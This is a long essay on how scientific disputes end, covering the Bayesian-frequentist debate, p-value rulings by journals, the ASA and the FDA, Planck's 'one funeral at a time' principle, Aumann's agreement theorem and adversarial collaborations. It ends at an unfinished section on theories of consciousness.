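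Bayesian and frequentist tests can reach opposite conclusions when the sample is very large. Robert mentions a test for extrasensory perception in which the p-value was 0.003, but the Bayes factor favoured the null hypothesis by 12 to 1.

Bayesian and frequentist approaches can also differ about when to stop a clinical trial. Forster, Novelli and Welch applied four frequentist and two Bayesian designs to data from DISC, a British trial that the pandemic had interrupted. All six designs led to the same conclusion as the trial about which treatment was better, but their recommendations about restarting recruitment differed, so they reached that conclusion with different amounts of data.

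### Whether the debate is over

Irizarry recommends what McMullin calls abandonment of the dispute. He thinks arguing about the two philosophies is unhelpful, because applied statisticians choose whichever technique suits the problem. A casino can rely on frequentist methods, while a baseball team may want Bayesian ones to avoid overpaying players who have merely been lucky. The case that smoking causes cancer rested on many studies, and he doubts that a Bayesian analysis would have changed it.

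Bayarri and Berger make the more limited claim that the debate over methods is "considerably muted" but the debate over philosophy should continue. They hope for an agreed body of standard procedures, but they list several conflicts over method, including how to adjust for multiple tests and whether the reason for stopping an experiment matters. They quote Leonard Savage on stopping rules. In 1952 he thought it scandalous that a colleague could propose ignoring them, but ten years later he could scarcely believe that people would "resist an idea so patently right".

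A heated exchange on X in March 2025 began when the biostatistician Frank Harrell posted a revised version of *My Journey from Frequentist to Bayesian Statistics* (2017). Norman Matloff, who collected the posts in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (2025), objected that a subjective prior expresses feelings, which researchers can't check against data and should keep out of medicine. Harrell called the objectivity of frequentist methods an "old illusion". Another participant asked what to tell a doctor who wants the probability that a particular patient will relapse within a year. Matloff said he would give the percentage of similar patients who relapse, and the participant replied that this answers a different question.

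Part of this quarrel is about labels, since Matloff accepts a prior based on earlier data and calls the analysis frequentist. But the disagreement is also practical. Harrell advises Bayesians to "politely decline" if anyone asks for the Type I error rate of their method, because people who see it will want to control it, which will remove most of the advantages of the Bayesian approach. Bayarri and Berger, however, recommend frequentist checks of this general kind. Irizarry's description may fit much everyday data analysis, but not a clinical trial whose sponsor and statistician disagree about which error rates to report.

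In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), Gelman proposed using Bayesian methods to produce inferences and frequentist methods to evaluate them, a division of labour he credits to Rubin. He calls frequentist evaluation "the only game in town" for comparing methods, but he defines it broadly enough to include averaging over plausible parameter values. One commenter limited the classical version to guarantees that hold at every parameter value, and pointed out that in some hard cases no Bayesian method can provide them. Robins and Ritov had claimed to find such a case.

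The comments soon returned to the oldest part of the dispute. One reader asked how a frequentist could give a probability that the crew would survive the next flight around the moon. The first commenter suggested fitting a regression to comparable past events. Another denied that this was frequentist, because nobody could repeat the flight often enough for the probability to describe a physical frequency.

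## Rulings by societies, journals and regulators: the p-value

While statisticians argue about foundations, editors have to accept or reject papers, and regulators have to approve or refuse drugs. Since 2015, several authorities have tried to set rules for how researchers should use the p-value. If such a ruling ended the dispute regardless of where the arguments stood, that would be closure in McMullin's sense.

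### A ban at one journal

Trafimow and Marks (2015), in *Editorial*, banned significance tests from *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, the journal they edited. Authors could submit papers containing p-values but had to remove every trace of them before publication. The editors argued that a p-value doesn't give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is what researchers want. They banned confidence intervals for a similar reason. Bayesian methods provide such probabilities, but often by treating all possibilities as equally likely at the start, so the editors would judge them case by case. They required descriptive statistics, including effect sizes, in place of tests and encouraged larger samples.

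The editors' premise is correct, and no competent frequentist denies it. But p-values are also used to control error rates, and the psychologist Daniel Lakens complained that the editors had never discussed this use. The American Statistical Association (ASA), in *ASA Comment on a Journal's Ban on Null Hypothesis Statistical Testing* (2015), reported concern among statisticians about the ban, though it appreciated the journal's worries about misuse. In 1999 a task force of the American Psychological Association, whose members included Donald Rubin, had declined to recommend a ban on significance tests, although some people had hoped it would.

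*Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* examines the 31 articles that the journal published in 2016, the first full year after the ban. Seven of them reported a total of 64 values of Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The reviewers used these values and the sample sizes to calculate approximate p-values, 32 of which were above 0.05. Of the 29 effects that psychologists conventionally call small, 20 had p-values above 0.05.

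Authors often described such results as real effects. One article on social protest reported an interaction of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.26. Its title nevertheless included the interaction, and a graph with a shortened vertical axis made it look larger. Another article devoted a page to differences between group averages, including one with a p-value of about 0.4.

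A few papers still contained p-values after the ban, and one team used a "c-value", which the reviewers recognised as a p-value calculated by resampling the data. The reviewers also suspected that some authors had run the usual tests and deleted them before publication, because the papers' first descriptions of effects mostly matched what a test would have shown. If so, the ban changed what authors reported more than how they reasoned.

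The review doesn't compare the journal with itself before the ban or with similar journals that allowed tests, so it can't show that the ban caused the overstatement. It also measures overstatement against the 0.05 threshold, which the editors rejected. But it undermines their hope that authors without p-values would be more careful. Readers who wanted to check a claim were worse off, because for 59 of the 64 effects they couldn't find out how many people were in each group.

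### The ASA's statement of 2016

Before its statement on p-values, the ASA had never taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, trace the decision partly to a question that George Cobb, a retired professor, posted to an online forum in 2014. Cobb said that colleges taught p = 0.05 because scientists and editors used it, and that scientists and editors used it because they had been taught it in college.

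Ronald Wasserstein, the ASA's executive director, recruited more than two dozen experts with differing views, and 20 of them met for two days in October 2015. After three months of drafts, the association's executive committee approved six principles:

- A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a statistical model.
- It doesn't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
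- Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
- Researchers should report all the analyses they ran, not only those with attractive p-values.
- A p-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect.
- By itself, it isn't a good measure of evidence.

Wasserstein and Lazar wrote that nothing in the statement was new. The experts had easily found both points of agreement and points of "intense disagreement". They debated at length whether a p-value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, a claim the final text includes. They left out statistical power and alternative hypotheses to keep the statement simple, which not everyone liked. It was published with 21 commentaries, including Yoav Benjamini's "It's not the p-values' fault" and Kenneth Rothman's "Disengaging from statistical significance".

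The American Statistical Association (ASA) said explicitly that it was not trying to "settle foundational controversies" with its statement on p-values. Its press release, *ASA Releases Statement on P-values and Statistical Significance*, was bolder, quoting Wasserstein as saying that the statement was meant to steer research into a "post p<0.05 era". A frequentist could accept all six of the statement's principles without wanting research to enter that era.

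### A lower threshold, or a justified one

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed keeping the p-value threshold but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Journals could still publish results between the two values, which would be called "suggestive". They thought that about one in eleven of the effects psychologists test for is real. Suppose, then, that researchers test for 1,100 effects, 100 of them real, in studies large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time at the old threshold.

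| Threshold | Sample size | Real effects found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | original | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 0.005 | original | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.005 | 70% larger | 80 | 5 | 6% |

The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms. But unless researchers can afford larger samples, it also loses 30 real effects.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that researchers should choose a threshold, called alpha, for each study and defend it before collecting data. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. They also thought larger samples would leave less money for replications and discourage studies of people who are hard to recruit, such as patients with rare genetic variants.

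Both sides drew on a project that had repeated published psychology experiments. Replications succeeded for 23 of 47 original results with p-values below 0.005, but for only 11 of 45 with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Benjamin's group saw this as a sign that a stricter threshold could help. Lakens and colleagues answered that the difference itself had a p-value of 0.015, so it was only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. They added that results just under 0.05 may replicate badly because some researchers keep reanalysing their data until the p-value falls below the threshold, and that a new threshold wouldn't necessarily stop this.

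The disagreement was about premises, since the arithmetic in the table isn't in doubt. Lakens and colleagues objected that nobody had good enough data to estimate the share of tested effects that are real, or had even specified whether that share applied to one researcher, one discipline or all of science. Their argument on this point is the stronger one. But their own remedy would require much more of researchers, and because it lets them choose the threshold, they may choose a convenient one.

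### "Statistically significant"

Lakens and colleagues also wanted researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". In March 2019 Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm made this the main recommendation of their editorial introducing a special issue of 43 papers in *The American Statistician*, an ASA journal. Researchers could still calculate p-values, but should report them as plain numbers, such as p = 0.08, without sorting them into significant and non-significant. The editors argued that the label adds nothing to the number and makes 0.049 and 0.051 look like different kinds of result. More than 800 researchers supported a commentary in *Nature* that week that made the same demand. According to *The Scientist*, the commentary's writers denied that they were trying to ban p-values.

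Haig (2019), in *The ASA's 2019 update on P-values and significance*, was surprised that the main recommendation of such an ambitious project was to drop a term. In the medical journal *JAMA*, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis opposed the change, and Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) replied in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical*. Mayo, who had signed the 2018 paper calling for an end to the term, warned in *P-Value Thresholds* against making significance a scapegoat.

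It was also unclear who had issued the ruling. The three editors wrote as individuals, but one of them ran the ASA, and they presented their advice as the step the ASA had stopped short of in its 2016 statement. In *Editorial Calls Time on ‘Statistically Significant’ in Research*, the ASA promoted the special issue as the start of a "new age" for science. Retraction Watch's first question in its 2019 interview, *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians*, began, "So the ASA wants to say goodbye".

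The ASA's president, Karen Kafadar, then convened a task force. *What’s the American Statistical Association gonna say in their Task Force* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes its original charge, which was to develop principles that the association could endorse and share with editors. Gelman and two allies worried that the result might become an official ASA statement and have enormous influence.

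In 2021, the task force published its conclusions in the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*. It explained that people might have mistaken the editorial for the policy of the American Statistical Association (ASA). The task force defended p-values and significance tests, "properly applied and interpreted", as important tools that researchers should not abandon. It considered thresholds helpful when someone has to act, provided that researchers choose them to suit the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. Lakens and colleagues had proposed a similar approach to thresholds.

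One reader wrote in a comment below the statement that it, like the editorial, was not official policy. Mayo welcomed the defence of testing, but she wrote in *Statisticians Rise Up To Defend (error statistical) Hypothesis Testing* (2021) that communication had seriously broken down in an association that needed a task force to distance itself from its own executive director.

The two documents differ less in substance than the quarrel suggests. The editors and the task force both kept p-values and wanted researchers to report uncertainty and avoid selective reporting. They disagreed about whether comparing a p-value with a threshold does more good than harm. That is a question about how researchers behave, which a committee of statisticians can't answer by deliberating.

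### The FDA and Bayesian drug trials

A drug regulator can't leave the matter open, because each application needs a decision. In trials with a frequentist design, the US FDA almost always wants a Type I error rate of at most 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour. In the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency sets out when a company may rest its main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis instead. The trial would succeed if

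Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

The company can set the trial's success criteria so that the Type I error rate stays at 2.5%. This suits trials that use Bayesian calculations to manage a complicated design, or that start from a prior with little information. The company can also interpret the posterior probability directly and ask whether, for example, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. Or it can weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, considering how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist.

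A simple case shows why the choice matters. Suppose an earlier trial put a drug's benefit at two standard errors above zero, and a new trial of the same size uses that result, at full weight, as its prior. If the company needs a 97.5% probability that the drug works, the new trial's estimate has to be only 0.77 standard errors above zero. A useless drug would do that well 22% of the time. The company could bring the error rate back to 2.5% by raising c, the required probability, to about 99.7%, but the new trial would then have to reach 1.96 standard errors, the same threshold it would face without the earlier trial. Harrell had this loss of the earlier trial's benefit in mind when he advised Bayesians not to report Type I error rates.

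The FDA accepts that the usual error rate may not be appropriate when a trial borrows information, but it requires the company to justify in advance which earlier data will inform the prior and how heavily. The company must also simulate what would happen if the new patients responded differently from the earlier ones, or not at all. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the message to companies goes beyond permission to use Bayesian methods.

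The agency had already made such decisions case by case. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, after a trial whose main analysis incorporated data from an earlier one. For two diabetes drugs, companies supplemented children's results with data from adults. The FDA's reviewers allowed this because the disease's biology is similar in both groups, although it progresses differently. That judgement would not carry over to another illness.

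The FDA announced the guidance on 12 January 2026 as a draft, marked "Not for Implementation", and invited comments for 60 days. It had promised the draft to industry in an agreement on the fees companies pay for drug reviews. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* nevertheless calls it the agency's clearest endorsement so far of Bayesian methods for the main analysis in drug approvals, where their role had been limited.

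The FDA has not chosen between the frequentist and Bayesian philosophies, and it points out that they define false positives differently. For a frequentist, the false positive rate is the share of useless drugs that would pass, which is 5% in the first row of the table above. For a Bayesian, it is the share of passing drugs that are useless, which is 38% in the same row.

### What each authority could enforce

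Trafimow and Marks controlled what their journal published, so they could remove most p-values from it. They could not make authors more cautious, and they had removed the numbers that would have shown which authors were incautious. The ASA controls neither journals nor university courses, so it had no direct way to break the circle that Cobb described. According to the three editors, the 2016 statement had over 294,000 views and over 1,700 citations by March 2019. Those figures measure attention, and the editors thought researchers needed a stronger push. Drug trials, at least, still use thresholds despite all the statements, and the FDA's usual limit is 2.5%.

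Some fields have changed their thresholds. Geneticists who scan whole genomes require p-values below 0.00000005, which is roughly 0.05 divided by a million tests. They needed the change because, at a threshold of 0.05, a million tests of genes with no effect would produce 50,000 false positives. Lakens and colleagues point out that the stricter threshold keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, so geneticists could adopt it without giving up the principle behind the old rule.

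The FDA is in a stronger position than a society because a company needs the agency's approval and can discuss the trial's design with it before the trial begins. If the FDA agrees to a Bayesian criterion, the company can recruit fewer patients or use old data that it would otherwise have ignored. By contrast, an author who replaces "significant" with "p = 0.03" may not have changed the analysis.

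## Whether generational turnover ends disputes

Editors and regulators can change what researchers report without changing what researchers believe. Max Planck, the physicist who started quantum theory, wrote in his autobiography that a new truth doesn't win by convincing its opponents, but because they eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". The economist Paul Samuelson shortened this to the saying that science progresses one funeral at a time.

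The remark combines three claims:

- Older scientists resist new ideas more than younger ones do.
- Eminent scientists of any age keep rivals out of their field while they are alive.
- Newcomers learn the new idea as students, so nobody has to convert them.

A dispute ends in resolution if newcomers accept an idea because they judge the evidence without prior commitments, but the ending is closer to closure if they accept it because their teachers did or because a powerful opponent has gone.

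Planck's own career is poor support for his claim. He was thinking of the resistance to his early work on the second law of thermodynamics. In a 1988 paper on geologists, Peter Messeri pointed out that by Planck's own account the opposition gave way in little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped to win the argument, was fourteen years older. Planck was also quick to accept other people's radical ideas. He was 47 when Einstein published relativity. According to *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007), Planck was one of its earliest supporters and spent most of his research time until 1908 developing it and persuading colleagues.

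### Age and the acceptance of new theories

Darwin, like Planck, looked to younger scientists to accept new ideas. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested this expectation on 67 British scientists. Nintil's *age and science*, a blog review of this research, gives their main figures. Ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, 50 of the 67 had accepted evolution. Their average age was 39.6, compared with 48.1 for the 17 who had not. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Given the 8.5-year gap, this implies that the scientists' ages had a standard deviation of about 12 years or more, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. Among those who accepted the theory, younger scientists did so no sooner than older ones.

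Messeri found that the first earth scientists to adopt plate tectonics tended to be senior. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to work on the assumption that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. In 1964 the gap was 23 years. It narrowed and then reversed only after 1966, when new evidence from the sea floor, magnetism and earthquakes had persuaded many geologists. Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career and senior scientists are better placed to take that risk, while younger scientists adopt the theory faster once it is respectable. By the early 1970s the great majority of earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics, which is much too soon for deaths and retirements to be the main cause.

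Nintil also describes studies of two other cases. Age had little or no effect on who accepted cliometrics (the use of statistics in economic history), and young scientists were no more likely than old ones to believe in polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist.

The best evidence for an effect of age comes from a chapter in the *Handbook of Genius* that covers almost 4,000 scientists in 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s. Scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to support the new idea, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents. The effect varied widely. The correlation between age and support was −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, so age accounted for about a quarter of the variation. For the nineteenth-century attempts to refute spontaneous generation, it was +0.09, too small to distinguish from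 zero. Younger scientists were more open to psychoanalysis, but its scientific standing is still disputed, so it is not clear that they judged it better than older scientists did.

Younger researchers try new ideas somewhat more often in everyday work. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015) searched nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for recently coined terms. According to Nintil's summary, about 22% of researchers at the start of their careers built on new ideas, compared with 15% of those forty years in. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to build on new ideas, which suggests that removing the older scientist would not always help.

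### The deaths of 452 eminent scientists

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested whether eminent scientists keep rivals out of their fields. The study started with 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, selected by funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

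They defined a star scientist's fields by subject. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had led 12 papers in his last five years. For each one, an algorithm searched the medical database PubMed for papers by any author with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. It found 72 for his 1998 *Science* paper on how yeast forms spores, and these made up one small field. The 452 scientists had 3,076 fields in all.

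A field might grow or shrink after a star's death for unrelated reasons, so Azoulay and colleagues compared each field with control fields. For Herskowitz's paper, they looked for other papers in *Science* in 1998 that had a similar number of co-authors and citations and whose senior author was a star of similar age who was still alive. They found ten, including one on hepatitis C, and built a field around each in the same way. In total, they had 31,142 control fields. Before the deaths, publication had followed similar trends in both sets of fields.

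The estimate compares the change in outsiders' output in fields that lost a star with the change in control fields. Suppose outsiders' papers fall from 100 to 80 a year in the control fields but only from 100 to 87 in the field that lost its star. The estimated effect of the death is then about 9% more papers (87/80). Real fields followed a similar pattern, with activity usually peaking about two years before the death and then declining in both groups.

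After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the control fields. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% (95% interval roughly 2.5% to 15%), the same figure as in the 2015 working paper. The total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The first two changes grew over time and occurred after both sudden and expected deaths.

The increase was largest among the most cited papers. Outsiders published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. They worked on the field's mainstream topics but drew on more recent research, most of it from outside the field. Most were established researchers who had published little or nothing in the field before. Few were young scientists starting out, and few had competed with the star.

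That fits the claim about eminence better than the claim about age. So does the paper's further finding that stars who died relatively young account for most of the effect. The effect for older stars was small and imprecisely estimated, although Planck had ageing opponents in mind.

### What had kept outsiders away

Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a panel that reviewed grants for the National Institutes of Health in their last five years, and only three had been journal editors, so it is unlikely that many had used such positions to block rivals' grants and papers. Azoulay and colleagues then split the fields at the median of each of several characteristics and estimated the rise in outsiders' papers separately for each half.

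| Characteristic | Rise in lower half | Rise in upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's research funding | 1% | 18% |
| Similarity of the field's papers to one another | 22% | 7% |
| Tendency of the field's authors to collaborate in cliques | 14% | 7% |
| Number of star's collaborators on grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the field's grants | 19% | 9% |

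The first two rows suggest that outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. The other rows, which cover only the more highly cited stars, suggest that a field can stay closed to outsiders after the star's death if it is close-knit or if surviving insiders control the money. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance. For instance, the −8% comes from a small group of fields and is not distinguishable from zero.

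In the 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They were more cautious in the published article, calling the effect on social welfare ambiguous because a leader who restricts entry may help a young field build on shared assumptions. The outsiders also didn't publish more overall, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other fields.

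*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) goes too far in describing the study as "empirically confirming" Planck's claim. The study tracks who publishes, who gets grants and who is cited. It doesn't measure whether a field had a disputed question or whether anyone answered it correctly, and a mistaken paper can collect many citations. Azoulay and colleagues say that the newcomers did not necessarily contradict what the field believed. The effect was not radical on an index of how far new papers displace their predecessors. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, endorses a narrower version of Planck's principle, in which resistance often depends on the position and influence of established scientists and not on age alone.

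### Statisticians and their successors

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very different structures, and suggest that succession may be smoother where people work alone or in small groups. Much of statistical theory is done that way, yet its disputes have continued after the people who started them died.

The dispute over whether Fisher's or Neyman's null hypothesis was worth testing outlasted both Fisher, who died in 1962, and Neyman, who died in 1981. Senn and Gelman were still arguing about it in 2013, and Bailey took up Fisher's side again in 2017. The personal feud did end, and perhaps people with no part in it found it easier to see merit in both hypotheses, as Wu and Ding did when they designed one test for the two. But the error in Neyman's algebra went uncorrected until Sabbaghi and Rubin worked through it 33 years after his death.

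Birnbaum's case also fits Planck's view poorly because he and Leonard Savage both changed their minds in mid-career. Birnbaum turned against his own conclusion, and Savage came to accept ignoring stopping rules. Birnbaum died in 1976, but Mayo, Evans and Dawid were still debating his proof in 2014, and it was verified in Lean fifty years after his death.

It is harder to say what ended the dispute over regression adjustment, because Freedman's death in 2008 and Lin's proof in 2013 both came before the agreement. The timing suggests that the proof mattered more, since Freedman's warning remained influential after he died and the advice changed only after Lin's theorem. But an earlier proof by Yang and Tsiatis had little effect, and Freedman might have raised new objections to Lin's version had he lived. Separating the two causes would require cases in which similar critics lived to see someone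 answer them, comparable to the control fields in the study of life scientists.

Three or four cases can't show how often turnover ends disputes. The philosopher David Hull, one of the three who studied Darwin's contemporaries, argues in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* that a case study can in principle refute a universal claim about science but can't confirm one, and that most such claims are hedged enough to require systematic, preferably quantitative, studies. The statisticians' disputes refute the claim that a dispute always ends when the people who began it die. But they are famous partly because they lasted, so they provide little evidence about ordinary disagreements that may have ended quietly when somebody retired.

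### Students, textbooks and departments

A dispute can outlive its founders because they train their successors. Neyman's student Sukhatme repeated his teacher's algebraic mistake, and Rubin's former student Gelman kept to Rubin's advice on covariates in the argument over M-bias. Both were following a way of setting up problems that they had learned, not being stubborn in Planck's sense. In Gelman's case, this made Pearl's argument hard to follow.

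A university department can keep a disagreement going from one generation to the next. When Karl Pearson retired in 1933, University College London divided his department between Fisher and Pearson's son Egon, and Neyman soon joined Egon's half. The two camps then taught in the same building. A department can also pass on the means of settling a dispute. In 1938 Neyman moved to Berkeley, where he built up a statistics department. Scheffé, Hodges and Lehmann, whose books kept potential outcomes in use, all taught there, as did Freedman, who based his critique on Neyman's model. Lin took his doctorate there, learned the same model, and used it to reach a different conclusion from Freedman's.

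Textbooks determine which disagreements students hear about. Fisher seems to have understood this when he tried to make Neyman teach from Fisher's books. George Cobb described a circle in which colleges teach p = 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges teach it. That circle can continue however many teachers and editors retire. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that textbooks in his field hid a dispute by merging Fisher's tests with those of Neyman and Egon Pearson into a single method, without telling students that its inventors had disagreed.

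Training can also change the balance between two camps without new evidence. Suppose they start equal in size, and in each generation members of one camp train an average of 1.2 successors each while members of the other train one. After five generations the first camp is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as large as the second and makes up 71% of the field. It has grown without anyone changing their mind, and it may be wrong. If both camps train successors at the same rate, the dispute can continue indefinitely.

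Turnover can favour the better theory only if evidence influences some scientists' opinions. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) simulates scientists who influence one another, some of whom also run experiments. Without replacement, groups that shared an opinion survived and became more extreme. When newcomers with moderate opinions replaced older members, the better theory gained ground, even though each newcomer was equally likely to start on either side. This happened only if the experimenters trusted their own results enough. The model is highly simplified, but it gives a reason to expect turnover to help less in a methodological dispute, where the two sides disagree about what an experimental result would show.

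Whether a dispute ends may depend more on what students learn than on how soon their teachers retire. If economics departments teach only potential outcomes and computer science departments teach only causal graphs, each new generation will inherit the quarrel between Rubin and Pearl. A student who has learned to translate between the two frameworks can still prefer one, but has less reason to dismiss the other as nonsense.

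## Joint experiments and structured debates between opponents

Opponents who don't want to leave a dispute to their students can try to settle it between themselves, and there is a mathematical argument that they should succeed. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if three conditions hold:

- They start from the same prior.
- Each updates it correctly on whatever they learn.
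- Their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

They don't need to have the same evidence, or even to show it to each other. Suppose someone draws the 1 from four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob, who haven't seen it, each estimate the probability that the card is the 1 or the 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has.

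1. Alice says 1/2. She would say this for a low card or a high one, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob says 1/3, because he can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart. Alice learns that the card isn't the 4.
3. Alice says 1/2 again. With a high card she would now know it was the 3 and say 0, so Bob learns that the card is low.
4. Bob says 1/2.

The proof of the theorem is short. Let M be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge, here the cards 1 and 2. M divides into the cases that Alice can tell apart. Since her probability, a, is common knowledge, it must be a in every one of those cases, and so it is also a on average over M. The same is true of Bob's probability, b. Both therefore equal the probability of the event given M:

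a = P(event | M) = b.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has contributed to this theory, writes in Overcoming Bias' *On Disagreement, Again* that it also implies such people can't foresee the direction in which their opinions will differ. For example, neither could say, "I expect your next estimate of the chance of rain to be higher than mine."

Experts in a long dispute rarely meet the first condition, a shared prior. Two Bayesians who judged the same sleeping drug ended at 69% and 20% because their priors differed. In a methodological dispute, experts also disagree about how probable each experimental result would be if each hypothesis were true. A prior in Aumann's sense includes those probabilities, so these experts don't share one.

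They often fail the third condition too, because an opponent's opinion is informative only to someone who trusts the reasoning behind it. Rubin thought the letters about M-bias came from a confused perspective, so they gave him no reason to change his view. Hanson would allow people to disagree with equally qualified opponents only if they have specific, strong evidence that the topic impairs most people's thinking. For example, his wife can safely disagree when he insists, half asleep, that he isn't snoring. But he warns that two equally biased people would each see the other's bias more easily than their own.

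### Adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together, with each side's predictions fixed in advance. It doesn't require a shared prior, only agreement about what each side's theory predicts. In its full form it has four steps:

1. The opponents agree on a question to which their theories give different answers.
2. They write down their predictions, and which results would count against each theory, before anyone sees the data.
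3. Neutral researchers collect and analyse the data, or a mediator oversees the work.
4. Everyone publishes the results together, with separate comments where they still disagree.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the idea of joint experiments between opponents, but Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already published jointly designed experiments on goal setting in 1988.

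Kahneman and Gary Klein's work on expert intuition consisted of several years of discussion, with no joint experiment. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds by recognising familiar patterns. Kahneman had studied confident judgements that turn out badly, such as those of stock pickers. In a 2009 paper subtitled "A failure to disagree", they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a good chance to learn its regularities. They also concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound. Neither man had to change his view much, because they had mostly been generalising from different kinds of expert.

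### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration required more of both sides. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the previous day. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth published a study in which 33,391 employed Americans, prompted on their phones, rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000.

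Killingsworth, Kahneman and their mediator, Barbara Mellers, began *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) by assuming that both results were valid. They suspected that the levelling off was real but confined to an unhappy minority, and looked for it in Killingsworth's data. They ranked people by happiness within each income band, then calculated how steeply happiness at each rank rose with log income below and above $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation.

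| Rank in happiness | Slope below $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

The first two slopes in the right-hand column are indistinguishable from zero. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. All these effects are small. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

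Kahneman and Killingsworth both changed their minds and explained how they had gone wrong. People with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the 2010 survey's positive questions, so the survey could identify unhappy people but couldn't separate the fairly happy from the very happy. Kahneman and Deaton had treated it as a measure of happiness in general. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the different patterns among the happiest and least happy people. Deaton did not take part, and a note in the paper says readers should not assume that he agrees.

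Arslan (2024), an outsider, then reopened the question in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointing out that the three had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump suddenly at the threshold. It did so among the unhappiest 15%, but their account doesn't explain why. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bent line did not clearly fit better than a straight one. If happiness levelled off, it did so only above $200,000, where there were few people.

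Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, objected to the claim that more money stops relieving the suffering of "the unhappy group". The analysis behind that claim compares different people at different incomes and adjusts for no other characteristics. Even if income alone caused the differences in happiness, the least happy 15% at one income need not be the same people as the least happy 15% at another. A higher income might lift someone miserable about debt out of the bottom group but leave a grieving person there.

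The collaboration therefore ended the disagreement between Killingsworth and Kahneman but didn't resolve the question by the field's standards. Arslan calls their account "conciliatory, but only thinly linked" to the statistical evidence. Two opponents looking for a result that makes both of them partly right may not test it as hard as a third party would.

### Two theories of consciousness

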